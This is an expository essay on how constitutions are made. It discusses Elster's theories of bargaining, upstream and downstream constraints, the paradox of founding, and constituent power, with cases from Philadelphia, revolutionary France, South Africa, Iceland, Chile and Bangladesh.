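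Spain's framers worked under pressure from the army, whose senior officers had served the dictator Francisco Franco, and the Basque separatist group ETA, which was killing police and soldiers. Elster says only that these forces heavily influenced the atmosphere, and it is difficult to show that the framers conceded any particular clause to avoid a coup. But some concessions look like attempts to reassure the army. The Communist Party accepted the monarchy and the national flag in 1977, days after the government legalized it. The constitution also declares the unity of the Spanish nation indissoluble and gives the armed forces the task of defending the country's territorial integrity.

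ETA got much less. The constitution allowed regional autonomy but not secession, and every attack gave hostile officers another argument against conceding more.

A coup was a real danger in Spain, where police uncovered a plot by officers in November 1978, a few weeks before the constitutional referendum. But most of the parties had reason to fear a coup, so none of the main ones could easily use the threat against the others. The shared danger may even have helped them agree, much as Madison would have expected. They kept committee meetings secret and could propose only individual provisions, not whole drafts. In 1931, by contrast, a narrow left-wing majority had imposed its own constitution on the rest of the country.

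### Where to hold the assembly

Elster recommends that a constituent assembly meet outside the capital and other major cities, and that armed forces stay away from the assembly. This would make it harder for crowds or soldiers to intimidate deputies.

Moving an assembly away from crowds without also keeping troops away can be worse than following none of this advice. Louis XVI's offer of Noyon or Soissons would have removed the assembly from the crowds with no guarantee that the troops would stay away. If the French deputies had met in a small town in July 1789, the king might have dissolved the assembly before it wrote anything. Someone must also be able to keep the army away, and in a crisis that person is often a party to the dispute.

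Distance also does not protect an assembly from pressure that can be applied from afar. Delaware could have looked for a foreign ally wherever the delegates met, and the officers who frightened the French parliament in 1958 began their revolt across the Mediterranean. The German assembly of 1919 moved to Weimar, but Elster still counts revolutionary workers and the victorious Allies among the forces that shaped its constitution. Foreign pressure can sometimes help the weaker side. The West German framers of 1948–49 used the fear of Communism to win concessions from the occupying powers.

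A constitutional convention does not always need a quiet location. Philadelphia was one of the largest American cities in 1787, and mutinous soldiers had driven Congress out of it four years earlier, but the convention had no such trouble. It met behind closed doors, so a crowd would have had difficulty finding out which delegates to threaten.

The advice therefore seems sound when the main danger is physical intimidation and both sides will keep their supporters away. It helps less when a party's strength comes from what it could do if the talks fail.

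### Why the numbers are hard to know

Nash's model assumes that both sides know what would happen without an agreement. Elster thinks bargaining theory can clarify how extra-political resources work but can hardly explain them completely. People in these situations are often overcome by fear, anger or enthusiasm, and they cannot easily estimate how likely different outcomes are. He writes that constitution-making then has "more of the opaqueness of battle than the calculability of parliamentary proceedings".

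Uncertainty can also prevent a deal. Suppose each side expects to get 60 out of 100 in a fight. No division can give both what they expect, so they may fight even though both would prefer a deal if they knew their real strength. Anger and enthusiasm probably make this mistake more likely, but calm negotiators can make it too.

In July 1789 neither the king nor the deputies could have confidently put numbers on their bargaining strength. Some of the French Guards, the regiment that normally kept order in Paris, had refused in June to act against the crowds. On 14 July a group of them brought cannon to the Bastille and helped capture it.

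## Limits set before the assembly meets, and where its authority comes from

Louis XVI himself summoned the assembly that defied him in July 1789. Constituent assemblies rarely create themselves, so whoever convenes them usually has wishes about what they should do.

Elster uses the term "upstream constraint" for a limit placed on the framers before they start to deliberate. Usually, one person or institution decides to convene an assembly and others choose its members, for example by election. Either can attach instructions about procedure, such as how the assembly should vote, or about substance, such as how much power the states should keep. Elster compares three assemblies that received such instructions.

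### Philadelphia, Versailles and Bonn

The American Congress had endorsed the Philadelphia convention "for the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation". The Articles could change only if every state legislature agreed. The delegates, nearly all chosen by the state legislatures, went against their instructions. They wrote a new constitution, asked specially elected state conventions to approve it instead of the legislatures, and declared that the approval of nine of the 13 states would be enough. They had good reason to drop the unanimity rule, since Rhode Island had blocked a national import duty by itself in 1782 and sent nobody to Philadelphia.

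Delaware's instruction to insist on an equal vote for each state fared better, since the states did get equal votes in the Senate. But Elster notes that Delaware's delegates had asked for this instruction. Having it probably helped them bargain, because they could tell the large states that they had no authority to give way.

In France, the three estates each chose deputies to the Estates General. Voters also drew up *cahiers*, lists of complaints and wishes for the deputies to take to Versailles. Many deputies had instructions to insist on voting by estate and to give the king an absolute veto in the new constitution. Voting by estate would have let the clergy and nobility outvote the commoners two to one. But the king had given the commoners as many deputies as the other two estates combined, so if each deputy had one vote, the commoners needed only a few defectors to win. Despite these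 instructions, the assembly chose to vote by head and later gave the king a veto that could only delay laws.

The Abbé Sieyès justified setting the instructions aside on the grounds that nobody could learn what the nation wanted from the *cahiers*. Deputies, he said, had to make proposals, listen and change their minds "to form in common a common will", which they could not do if their voters had already fixed their votes. This is a good argument for free deliberation, but it also suited deputies who disliked their instructions. It left them in an awkward position, because their claim to speak for the nation depended on the voters whose wishes they were ignoring.

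In West Germany, the American, British and French occupiers called for a constitution in the summer of 1948. The state legislatures selected the delegates, in proportion to population as the Allies required. The Allies wanted the states to keep most powers, because they feared a strong central government could lead to another dictatorship. They also wanted to approve the text and then put it to a referendum. German politicians were afraid of making the division of their country look permanent, so they called the assembly a "Parliamentary Council" and the constitution a "Basic Law".

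The Germans argued that a referendum campaign would give Communists an opening for propaganda, and that an excessively decentralized Germany would be easy for Communists to take over. The Communist seizure of power in Prague that February made their case strong. They also took advantage of divisions among the Allies, including Britain's wish to stop paying for the occupation soon. The Allies gave up the referendum but only some of their demands for decentralization.

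### Why conveners lose control

Elster sums up the relation between an assembly and its creators in two opposing slogans, "Let the kingmaker beware of the king" and "Let the king beware of the kingmaker". The king is the assembly, and in all three cases it mostly prevailed over its creators. Elster thinks this was to be expected in Philadelphia and Paris. He reasons that a constituent assembly is needed only if the old regime is flawed, and in that case, he asks, "why should the assembly respect its instructions?"

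Elster recognizes that the German case is more complicated. The Allies were not the regime that had failed, and they gave up some of their demands mainly because the Cold War made them want a stable West Germany quickly. They secured others because they still controlled the country and could reject the text. A convener's remaining power therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the framers respect the convener.

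Many conveners have kept that power. Ginsburg and colleagues report that Nigeria's military rulers reserved the final edit of a constitution for themselves. The constituent assembly had written a clause that would have made taking part in a coup punishable by law, and the rulers removed it as "tautological". Philadelphia and Versailles are famous partly because the framers broke free of their conveners, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

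A convener who chooses the right members hardly needs to instruct them. Louis XVI chose badly when he let parish priests represent the clergy. Bishops would have been safer for him, because many of the priests joined the commoners in June 1789.

### The paradox of founding

If the delegates in Philadelphia could ignore Congress, it is unclear where they got the authority to replace it. This is the paradox of founding. A founding body needs authority that only the political order it is about to create could give it.

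Rousseau describes a psychological form of the problem in *The Social Contract* (Book II, chapter 7). People become public-spirited by living under good laws, but to accept such laws they would already have to be "before law what they should become by means of law". Rousseau's solution is a lawgiver, an exceptionally wise person who understands human passions without sharing them. The lawgiver drafts the laws but holds no office and cannot enact them, because only the people have that right. Rousseau's example is Lycurgus, who gave up the throne before he gave Sparta its laws. Because the lawgiver cannot use force and ordinary people would not understand his reasoning, he tells them that the laws come from the gods.

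Rousseau's lawgiver is impartial because he gains nothing from his own laws. *Time and Sequence in Changes of Constitutional Regimes* (Arato, 2014) lists modern devices with a similar purpose, such as barring framers from later election. But Rousseau's solution relies on deception, and an impostor can also claim to speak for the gods. Rousseau admitted that anyone could carve stone tablets or bribe an oracle. He thought a true lawgiver's work could be recognized by how long it lasted, but people have to decide whether to accept the laws before they can apply that test.

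Sieyès explained a constitution's authority without appealing to the gods. In *What Is the Third Estate?*, a pamphlet he published in January 1789, he distinguished constituent power, the power to make a constitution, from the constituted powers that exist under one. Kings, parliaments and courts are constituted powers, so they cannot change the constitution that created them. Constituent power belongs to the nation, which exists before any constitution and which no legal form can bind. A large nation cannot gather in one place, so it gives extraordinary representatives a special commission to exercise this power.

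Sieyès's theory of constituent power would explain why framers may overrule a king, but someone still has to decide who belongs to the nation and who speaks for it. Sieyès excluded the privileged orders from the nation. The deputies of 1789 also lacked the special commission his theory required, because voters had elected them to a traditional Estates General under the king's rules. Arato objects that, in practice, the theory always lets a part of the people stand in for the whole.

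In *On Revolution* (1963), the political theorist Hannah Arendt called the problem a vicious circle, because "those who get together to constitute a new government are themselves unconstitutional". She thought Sieyès had escaped the circle only by building on something worse, a national will that can change from day to day and that any dictator can claim to embody. In her view, the Americans did better because their towns, counties and states were already governing themselves and sent delegates under known rules. These communities then bound themselves to one another by promises. Arendt also believed that the act of founding could itself become a source of authority, which later generations would renew by amending and adding to the constitution.

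Arato points out that Arendt's answer works only for a society already made up of small republics that want to federate. A country emerging from a dictatorship rarely has such republics. Even in America the answer is incomplete, because the states had sent their delegates to revise the Articles of Confederation, and many people in those states had no say in choosing anyone.

The French philosopher Jacques Derrida examined the American Declaration of 1776 in a lecture later published as *Declarations of Independence*. The signers claimed to act by the authority of the "good People of these Colonies", but until independence no American people legally existed to authorize them. "The signature invents the signer," Derrida wrote. He also noticed that the signers declared that the colonies "are, and of Right ought to be" free, which leaves it unclear whether they were reporting their independence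 or creating it. Derrida thought they needed this ambiguity, because a mere report would have been unnecessary and an openly new creation would have left them without any right to sign. They appealed to God for the authority they lacked.

Bonnie Honig, a political theorist, compared these two accounts in a 1991 essay with the same title as Derrida's. Arendt wanted promises alone to be enough, and regretted that the Americans had also appealed to God and self-evident truths. Honig agrees with Derrida that founders cannot do without an appeal of this kind, but she argues that if no founding is ever fully authorized, later citizens have good reason to question and change what the founders made. Her argument supports making a constitution amendable, but it does not settle whether an assembly may ignore its instructions.

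### Necessity in place of authority

In an emergency, framers can avoid the question of authority by pointing to the danger. On 16 June 1787 William Paterson of New Jersey told the Philadelphia convention that if the confederation was radically wrong, the delegates should go home and "obtain larger powers, not assume them of ourselves". Edmund Randolph of Virginia replied that with the salvation of the republic at stake, it would be "treason to our trust, not to propose what we found necessary". Randolph was arguing that the danger excused the delegates from needing the authority, rather than that they had it.

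Madison gave a more careful defense in *The Federalist 40*. He also appealed to necessity, but added that the convention had only made a recommendation, which would have no force unless the people approved it. On this view, the framers' authority comes afterwards, from ratification.

Necessity is a weak basis for authority, because the people who benefit from an emergency are often the ones who declare it. *The Elite Threat to Constitutional Transitions* (Partlett, 2016) describes how Armenia's president, Levon Ter-Petrosyan, put a constitution with strong presidential powers to a referendum in 1995, after banning the main opposition party and closing opposition newspapers. He warned that the country would fall into civil war if voters rejected his draft.

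Even a real emergency justifies only some of what framers do. The weakness of Congress in 1787 was a good reason to let it collect taxes, but had little bearing on how to elect a president. Framers who have to act quickly on urgent questions can easily settle unrelated ones at the same time.

### The case against constituent power

The theory of constituent power, in its usual form, gives the people an unlimited power to replace their constitution, which no existing institution may restrain. It is still part of mainstream legal thought in many countries in the continental European tradition, but some scholars think it has done more harm than good. *Is it time to abandon the theory of constituent power?* (Verdugo, 2023) reviews the objections of critics, who say that the theory does not describe how real foundings happen and that it can help populist or authoritarian leaders get rid of institutions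 that stand in their way.

Hugo Chávez, who had read the philosopher Antonio Negri's book on constituent power, used the idea to justify replacing Venezuela's constitution. Rafael Correa in Ecuador and Evo Morales in Bolivia made similar appeals, and the theory had also played a part in the rise of Pinochet's constitution in Chile. Verdugo argues that what such leaders did is compatible with the theory, not an abuse of it, because the theory places no legal limits on constituent power.

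Other scholars have tried to defend the theory by adding democratic limits to it, arguing that a constitution that violates those limits does not express constituent power. Verdugo objects that a country changing its constitution in response to a crisis is unlikely to have the favorable democratic conditions this version requires, and that if it does have them, there is no justification for such a radical idea.

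The first half of this dilemma fits what is known about crises. The second half is weaker, because a country can have fair elections and still have a constitution that a small minority can block anyone from changing. The Americans were in roughly that position under the Articles of Confederation. People in such a country need some justification for going outside the rules, but it does not have to be a claim to unlimited power.

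### South Africa's 34 principles

South Africa's negotiators faced the paradox of founding as a practical problem in the early 1990s. The white minority government and the liberation movements, the largest of which was the African National Congress (ANC), agreed that the country needed a new constitution but not on who should write it. The Constitutional Court of South Africa describes the deadlock in *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996). The liberation movements insisted that only democratically elected representatives could write a constitution, which ruled out everyone in the negotiations, including themselves. The government and other minority groups were prepared to give up power, but wanted to help design the new system first.

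In November 1993 South Africa's negotiators agreed to make the constitution in two stages. They wrote an interim constitution and attached 34 principles that the final one would have to follow. South Africans of all races elected a parliament in April 1994, and its two chambers sat together as the Constitutional Assembly. The assembly had two years to adopt a text by a two-thirds majority. The text would have no legal force until a new Constitutional Court certified that all its provisions complied with the principles.

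The assembly adopted its text on 8 May 1996 with about 86 percent of its members in favor. The court then invited objections from anyone. Five political parties and 84 other objectors responded with some 2,500 pages of written arguments. On 6 September the judges refused to certify the text.

One of the 34 principles required that the provinces' powers not be substantially weaker than under the interim constitution. The judges found, for example, that provinces would lose direct control over their police commissioners, who would answer only to a national commissioner. They also found that the text did not protect the bill of rights well enough against amendment and wrongly shielded a labor law from constitutional review.

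The assembly passed an amended version on 11 October, five weeks after the ruling, according to ConstitutionNet's *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution*. The court certified it in December. According to the summary on LawLibrary, a South African legal database, the judges found that the provinces' powers were still reduced, but no longer substantially.

### Why the principles held

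South Africa's framers obeyed the principles set for them in advance, even though they were replacing a discredited regime. Elster's explanation for why assemblies disobey suggests that they did so because the principles were an agreement between the old regime and its main opponents, so the ANC could not dismiss them as orders from apartheid's leaders. The preamble to the interim constitution called them a "solemn pact".

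The instructions were also enforceable. South Africa's final text had no legal force without the court's approval, whereas Congress could do little in 1787 when the Philadelphia delegates exceeded their mandate. The upstream constraint was therefore also a downstream one, a limit that arises because someone else must approve the text. Defying the court would also have meant attacking the basis of the assembly's own authority, because both bodies owed their existence to the interim constitution.

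The ANC held 312 of the assembly's 490 seats, or 64 percent, and needed 327 to adopt a constitution. It would have had to win over other parties even without the principles, which reduced what it could gain by defying the judges. Obeying also required fairly few changes, since the judges objected to particular provisions and left most of the text alone. A ruling against something the ANC considered essential would have been a much harder test of its willingness to obey.

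The arrangement weakened democratic control. The Heritage Portal, a South African history site, observes that an unelected court judged the work of the country's highest democratic body, using principles that unelected negotiators had written. The decision was also final, and the judges noted that they would be unable to correct a mistaken certification, "however manifest" the error. Yet without the principles, the minority might not have agreed to elect an assembly at all.

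### Founding in stages

South Africa's success has encouraged the idea that countries in crisis should not try to write a permanent constitution straight away. Jackson (2008), in *What's in a name?*, accepts Elster's first paradox and concludes that a country emerging from conflict is unlikely to produce a lasting constitution "at one blow". Trying can damage the trust in legal institutions that a constitution needs. She therefore suggests that countries also consider temporary or gradual approaches.

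An interim constitution can lower the stakes. A minority that would never accept permanent rule by the majority may accept temporary rules, because it will get another chance to negotiate. But Jackson notes that the stakes rise again if the interim text limits what the final one may contain, as it did in South Africa. A group that expects to grow stronger, perhaps through higher birth rates or foreign help, may still prefer to wait.

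Staging is an appealing answer to Elster because the urgency of a crisis pushes people into a first agreement, but they write the lasting text once things have calmed down. This may bring back the second paradox, since people who are no longer in danger may not bother to finish. Hungary rewrote most of its Communist-era constitution in 1989 but did not replace it in the 1990s. In 2010 one party won two-thirds of the seats, and it then adopted a new constitution without the support of the others. Arato blames the Hungarians for postponing the final stage indefinitely and leaving it to whoever could get a two-thirds majority. South Africa's two-year deadline reduced the risk of such a delay.

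Arato thinks the order of the stages matters even more than the time they take. The people who write the first election rules cannot have been elected under them. He recommends that all the main groups first negotiate an interim constitution, then hold elections, and only then write the final text. Before the first free election, nobody knows how strong each party is, so nobody can easily tilt the rules in their own favor. He compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it.

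In Tunisia, a broad commission negotiated a fairly proportional electoral rule before the 2011 vote, whereas Egypt's military council imposed the interim rules. Egypt's elections came early, and the new parliament's majority could then shape the constituent assembly to its liking. Activists tried to bind the assembly to agreed principles, as South Africa had done, and judges tried to change its composition, but by then the election winners had little reason to give way.

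Most of Iraq's Sunni drafters were appointed after the 2005 election. Arato believes appointing them might have worked earlier, when all of Iraq's leaders were appointees, but the new members had much less legitimacy than colleagues who had just won seats.

Arato concedes that nobody can rigorously prove that fairer processes lead to more stable constitutions. He also thinks the full model suits only countries where "one elite can no longer, and the other cannot yet rule". It is therefore hard to judge how much the stages themselves contribute, since two sides that cannot win outright have reason to compromise under almost any procedure. A side that has already won can write the interim rules alone, as Syria's new rulers did in 2025.

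Staging the process does not solve the paradox of founding, because the first negotiators still have no mandate. But they can admit this, since they claim only the authority to get the country to an election, which is a much smaller claim than speaking for the whole people.

### A special assembly or the ordinary legislature

South Africa's Constitutional Assembly was also the country's parliament, contrary to one of Elster's main recommendations, that a specially convened assembly should write the constitution. He thinks legislators will tend to favor their own institution. In the 1995 essay he predicted that they would strengthen parliament, keep the existing number of chambers, and make the constitution easy for themselves to amend. The new constitutions of Eastern Europe mostly fit these predictions, although many of them also created surprisingly strong constitutional courts. But every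 constituent assembly in the region was also a legislature, so Elster could not check whether special assemblies would have behaved differently.

Ginsburg and colleagues made that comparison with constitutions from around the world. They grouped them by who had dominated the process, then scored each constitution from 0 to 1 by how many of 21 powers it gave the legislature.

| Who dominated the process | Constitutions | Average legislative power |
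|---|---|---|
| Special constituent assembly | 103 | 0.38 |
| Special assembly that then became the legislature | 26 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary legislature | 178 | 0.37 |
| Executive | 84 | 0.30 |
| Other | 20 | 0.20 |

When ordinary legislatures wrote constitutions, they gave themselves no more power than special assemblies gave to future legislatures. Constitutions from executive-led processes gave legislatures significantly less power. Both results held after adjustment for changes over time. Countries that already favor strong parliaments may also be more likely to let parliament write the constitution, but this would make legislatures look more self-serving than they are, so it cannot explain why legislatures and special assemblies did not differ.

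The researchers call these results preliminary. Members of a special assembly may hope to sit in the next parliament, which would give them much the same interest as legislators. The index also covers only formal powers, and legislators could favor themselves in other ways, as the Czech framers did with their immunity from prosecution. Still, the evidence does not support Elster's main reason for preferring special assemblies, and it suggests that presidents are the greater danger.

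Partlett reaches a similar conclusion from 17 post-Communist countries where politicians really competed for power. Parliaments led constitution-making in 12 of them and presidents in the other five. Most of the parliament-led constitutions were followed by peaceful changes of government. All five of the president-led ones created presidencies that no other institution could check.

These presidents got around their parliaments by appealing directly to the people. In Russia, Boris Yeltsin won an April 1993 referendum on confidence in his leadership, claimed the result gave him the right to reshape the state, and appointed a convention to work on his draft constitution. In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko dismissed the head of the electoral commission days before a 1996 referendum that greatly increased his powers. Partlett argues that having to bargain in parliament would have restrained such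 leaders.

But none of the 17 countries had the elected special assembly that Elster recommends, so they test his advice only indirectly. Presidents who could push parliament aside were probably stronger to begin with, which might explain both the process and the result. Parliaments can also abuse the process, as Hungary's did in 2011. Self-interest does not always lead to a bad text. In Bulgaria and Romania, former Communists controlled the parliaments that wrote the constitutions but expected to lose later elections, so Partlett thinks they had good reason to protect the losers.

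Colombia and Venezuela provide a more direct test, because both elected special assemblies in the 1990s. Arato reports that Colombia's president negotiated an unusually proportional electoral rule with the main parties, and no party dominated the resulting assembly. The assembly kept to its agreed rules even though the Supreme Court had declared it sovereign, and the constitution it wrote in 1991 is still in force. In Venezuela in 1999, Chávez set the electoral rule himself through a referendum. His supporters won an enormous majority of the seats and took five months to finish a constitution that gave the president much more power.

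## Limits set by the need for approval

South Africa's framers knew that a court would check their text before it could take effect. Most framers likewise need approval from someone, such as voters, a king, an occupying power or the states of a federation. This need limits the text even if nobody gives the framers instructions, because they can work out what the approver would refuse and leave it out.

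If they do this well, the approver never has to refuse anything. A powerful approver and a powerless one can therefore both produce a long run of approvals, which makes the constraint hard to measure.

### When a veto counts

The need for approval affects a draft only if the framers have a fair idea of what the approver wants and believe that the approver might reject the draft. The likelihood of rejection depends on what would happen afterward. Voters can be choosy if rejecting the draft would leave them with a decent constitution, but they may accept almost anything if their state has collapsed.

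Michel (2017), in *The Process of Constitution-Making*, built a model of this choice. Framers decide how tightly the constitution will limit the government. They expect to govern, so they are tempted to leave themselves room to take citizens' property. Citizens want tighter limits, but if they reject the draft, they have to wait for another assembly to write a new one. Let U be what the draft is worth to voters, E what they expect the next one to be worth, and d the discount factor they apply to the wait. They approve if:

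U ≥ d × E

A crisis lowers d because waiting becomes more dangerous. Suppose E is 100, and a constitution with no limits on the government would still be worth 45 to voters because it would restore basic order.

| Discount factor (d) | Least that voters will accept | Would they approve a draft with no limits on the government? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | No |
| 0.6 | 60 | No |
| 0.4 | 40 | Yes |

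In this example, a severe enough crisis lets the framers write whatever they like. Michel points out that a crisis also gives framers more reason to take what they can, since they cannot be sure the constitution will last. Referendums would then do little to restrain framers in a severe crisis, when restraint is most needed.

The model assumes that framers can predict the vote exactly and that they lose everything if voters reject the draft. Real framers misjudge voters, and some would rather see a draft fail than compromise.

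### Nine states out of thirteen

Delegates in Philadelphia often argued about what the states would accept. On 7 August 1787 Gouverneur Morris proposed that only landowners should vote for the House of Representatives. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut replied that people would not readily accept a constitution that took away their vote. The convention rejected the proposal and let each state keep its own voting rules. Some delegates also objected on principle, but Elster is surely right that the framers could not ignore the states' interests.

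The delegates in Philadelphia misjudged one demand. When George Mason of Virginia asked for a bill of rights in September 1787, every state delegation present voted against it. Opponents of the Constitution then made its absence one of their main complaints. The Massachusetts convention ratified by only 187 votes to 168, after supporters of the Constitution had agreed to recommend amendments. Virginia and New York also ratified narrowly and asked for changes. Formally, the state conventions could only accept or reject the text, but rejection was likely enough for them to extract promises. Ten amendments took effect in 1791.

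The framers' nine-state rule also made refusal less attractive. A state that said no could no longer keep the Articles of Confederation in force for everyone, and might be left outside a union of its neighbors. Opponents had a large majority in New York's convention when it opened in June 1788, but news soon arrived that nine states had ratified, and in July New York ratified too, by 30 votes to 27. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when it ratified by 34 votes to 32, shortly after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

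Whoever convenes an assembly often decides who must approve its work, so Elster finds the line between upstream and downstream constraints somewhat arbitrary. Framers who can defy their convener can also change the approval rule, as the Americans did, and the West Germans too when they avoided a referendum. Elster concludes that a rule framers can ignore does not constrain them.

### The king's claim to a veto

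Louis XVI claimed the right to veto the French constitution. Elster thinks the king was certain to use it unless the constitution gave him a veto over future laws, so even deputies who disliked a royal veto had a reason to grant one.

On 11 September 1789 the assembly voted to give the king a veto that could only delay laws. Three days later it decided to wait for him to approve the August decrees against feudal privilege before setting how long the delay could last. He soon agreed to publish them, and the assembly then let his veto hold up a law for two legislatures. The king could still use his approval to bargain at this stage, though he got much less than the absolute veto he wanted.

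Louis XVI's position collapsed on 5 October. That day he gave only qualified approval to the Declaration of the Rights of Man and the first articles of the constitution. A crowd from Paris then reached Versailles, and that evening he accepted both texts without conditions. He moved to Paris the next day under pressure from the crowd.

Louis XVI tried to flee France in June 1791 but failed, and the assembly suspended him. When the deputies presented the finished constitution in September, he could still formally refuse it, but he would have lost the throne, so he accepted. His consent was still useful to the deputies as a sign of legitimacy, but they no longer had to limit what they wrote in order to get it.

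### Iceland: a yes vote that parliament ignored

Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, and protests brought down the government in January 2009. In November 2010 voters elected 25 people to a constitutional assembly that excluded sitting members of parliament. The Supreme Court annulled the election over technical faults, so parliament appointed nearly all the winners to a constitutional council. The council wrote a draft in four months and adopted it unanimously in July 2011.

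On 20 October 2012, 67 percent of voters supported using the draft as the basis for a new constitution, on a turnout of 49 percent. The referendum was only consultative, but Elster, who visited Iceland that year, predicted that parliament would find it hard to override the people's moral authority. He was thinking of Norway, whose parliament had respected two consultative votes against joining the European Union and its predecessor.

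He was wrong about Iceland. Parliament ended its session in March 2013 without voting on the new constitution. In April's election, voters returned to power two parties that had governed together for years before the crash, and the new government did not take up the draft.

The referendum could hardly have shaped the draft, since parliament decided to hold it only after the council had finished. The approval that counted was parliament's, because under the 1944 constitution two successive parliaments, with an election in between, had to pass any change. The council still proposed giving every vote equal weight, which would have taken away rural districts' extra seats. Elster had recommended in 1995 that legislatures should not have a central place in ratification. Iceland is a good example of why, because its members of parliament were judging a plan that threatened some of their own seats.

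Parliament was also under little pressure to approve the draft. The economy was recovering by 2013 and the old constitution still worked. The draft had some public support, but only about a third of the electorate had voted for it, and household debt was a bigger issue than the constitution in the 2013 campaign.

### Chile: two drafts, two rejections

A rise in metro fares in Santiago set off mass protests across Chile in October 2019. Within a month, most parties had agreed to let voters decide whether to replace the constitution, a much-amended version of Pinochet's 1980 text. In October 2020, 78 percent voted to replace it.

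Left-wing and independent candidates dominated the convention that Chilean voters elected in May 2021. The right won 37 of the 155 seats, too few to block anything under the two-thirds rule. The convention's 388-article draft declared Chile a "plurinational" state, replaced the Senate and guaranteed many social rights. On 4 September 2022, 62 percent of voters rejected it.

The delegates always knew that voters would have to approve their text, but they were poorly placed to know what these voters wanted. Voting was voluntary in 2020 and 2021 but compulsory in 2022, when nearly 7.9 million people voted against the draft, more than the total who voted in 2020. Polls showed rejection ahead from about April 2022, but by then the convention had already adopted many of the articles. In August the governing parties promised to amend the text if voters approved it. The referendum therefore influenced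 what politicians promised to do with the draft more than it influenced the draft itself.

Voters could also reject the proposed constitution at little risk, because the unrest had died down and leading politicians from several camps had said that a rejection would lead to another attempt to write one.

For Chile's second attempt at a new constitution, Congress set 12 principles in advance and appointed 24 experts to write a first draft. An elected council could then amend the draft by a three-fifths vote. In May 2023 right-wing parties won more than three-fifths of the council's seats, so they could make changes without the left. The largest of them, the Republican Party, had opposed replacing the constitution at all.

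The council moved the experts' compromise to the right. Some of its additions, such as exempting people's main homes from property tax, look like attempts to win votes, so the coming referendum probably did affect this text. But on 17 December 2023, 56 percent of voters rejected it as well. Left-wing parties that had wanted for decades to get rid of Pinochet's constitution campaigned to keep it because they thought the new text was worse.

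President Gabriel Boric said that his government would not try a third time. By then, many Chileans were more worried about crime and the cost of living than about a new constitution. The 78 percent of voters who wanted a new constitution in 2020 had never agreed on what should be in it. In both attempts, one side had enough seats to write the text without the other. The need for approval stopped two one-sided drafts, but it did not get the framers to write a moderate one.

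### Bangladesh: approval before the drafting

Student-led protests drove Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina from power in August 2024. The interim government that followed set out to reform the constitution through the July National Charter. The Daily Star's *Citizens have already answered the ‘amendment or reform’ question* (2026) traces the charter to 11 reform commissions and months of talks with about 30 parties. The charter would limit prime ministers to ten years in office and create a 100-member upper house, among other changes.

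Bangladesh's interim government and most parties adopted the charter on 17 October 2025, according to *Who has the mandate to change Bangladesh's Constitution* (Hossain, 2026). Nearly 69 percent of voters backed constitutional reform on 12 February 2026, the day of the parliamentary election.

The election brought the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) to power. The new members of parliament were also meant to sit as a Constitution Reform Council, but the BNP declined to take the council oath, as the Indian news agency IANS's *Bangladesh* (2026) reports. The BNP and the opposition alliance, led by the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami, both say that the constitution needs major changes. The government wants parliament to make them under Article 142, the normal amendment procedure, while the opposition wants a separate reform council to carry out the referendum result. Their dispute over whether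 the referendum created an authority above parliament is close to Sieyès's distinction between constituted and constituent power.

The referendum probably did little to shape the charter. Voters were judging a package of proposals that the parties had already negotiated, and the negotiators' more immediate problem was getting the parties to sign. Voters also had no finished constitution to approve. A vote held before the drafting works more like an instruction, and whoever controls parliament can decide how much of it to follow.

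Parliament set up a special committee on amendments in July, according to the state news agency BSS (*Special committee for constitution amendment formed*, 2026). In September the chief whip promised that parliament would carry out all the signed proposals (BSS, *All signed proposals of July Charter will be implemented*, 2026). The promise may mean less than it seems to, because the BNP had recorded its dissent from several proposals when it signed. On 3 December the committee, which had held nine consultation meetings, decided to prepare its report and hoped to finish within the month (The Bangladesh Today, *Special committee hopes to prepare report on constitutional amendments by Dec*, 2026).

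The will for change has lasted better than in Iceland. The opposition says it will keep campaigning in parliament and on the streets, and the home minister, Salahuddin Ahmed, has warned that the government cannot wait for the opposition indefinitely. But the alliance behind the uprising has split, and the BNP can govern under the old constitution in the meantime. Hossain suggests that the government might change the constitution without its rivals, but a member of the committee says it does not want to.

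### Do referendums restrain framers?

Michel collected the results of 136 referendums on new constitutions held between 1945 and 2012. On average, 83 percent of voters said yes, and only four drafts failed. This could mean that framers were careful to write what voters wanted, or that voters had no real choice.

Michel tested part of the model by checking whether voters were more likely to say yes during domestic conflict, measured with an index based on *New York Times* reports of events such as riots, strikes and assassinations. They generally were, but the effect was small and unreliable. In the most favorable of the five main versions of the analysis, a large rise in conflict (one standard deviation) went with about 2 percentage points more support. The effect was statistically significant only in that version, and only by a lenient threshold. Rigged results may have hidden a real effect.

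The four failures were in Uruguay in 1980, Albania in 1994, Zimbabwe in 2000 and Kenya in 2005. Michel notes that all four countries were fairly calm and that the drafts gave the executive a lot of power, which fits the model. The list omits France, where 53 percent of voters rejected a draft in May 1946, a year after the war in Europe ended. That draft concentrated power in a single-chamber parliament. A new assembly added a weak second chamber, and voters narrowly approved the revised text in October. France was hardly back to normal, but its working provisional government let voters say no without risking chaos, so having a fallback seems to matter more than calm.

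Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount (2008), in *The Citizen as Founder*, compared the texts of 413 constitutions and counted how many of six kinds of public office voters could fill by election. The average was 2.26 for constitutions that went to a referendum and 1.8 for the others. Of those that needed a referendum, 87 percent also provided for referendums in ordinary government, compared with 45 percent of the whole sample. Ginsburg and colleagues found that constitutions approved by referendum were more likely to contain nearly every category of right.

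One would expect these differences if framers wrote with voters in mind. But framers who favor democracy may choose both a referendum and a more democratic text, as both papers acknowledge. Framers can also promise rights they do not intend to respect.

### Why generals hold referendums

In Ginsburg and colleagues' data, military regimes held ratifying referendums for 47 of the 92 constitutions they made (51 percent), compared with about 23 percent of the full sample of 460. Timing may explain some of this gap, since referendums became more common in the twentieth century. Still, military regimes would probably avoid referendums if they reliably restrained framers.

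A regime can claim popular consent whenever a referendum passes. But the need for approval restrains the framers only if people could vote no without unacceptable consequences, and if the framers know this while they are writing. A regime that controls the press, the timing and the count can often win approval without having to limit what it writes. Pinochet held his referendum in September 1980 without electoral registers and while parties were banned, and reported 67 percent in favor. Myanmar's generals held theirs in May 2008, about a week after a cyclone had killed tens of thousands of people, and reported 92 percent in favor.

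A regime can still lose such a vote. Less than three months after Pinochet's referendum, Uruguay's military government lost its own, despite a heavy media campaign that linked a no vote to communism.

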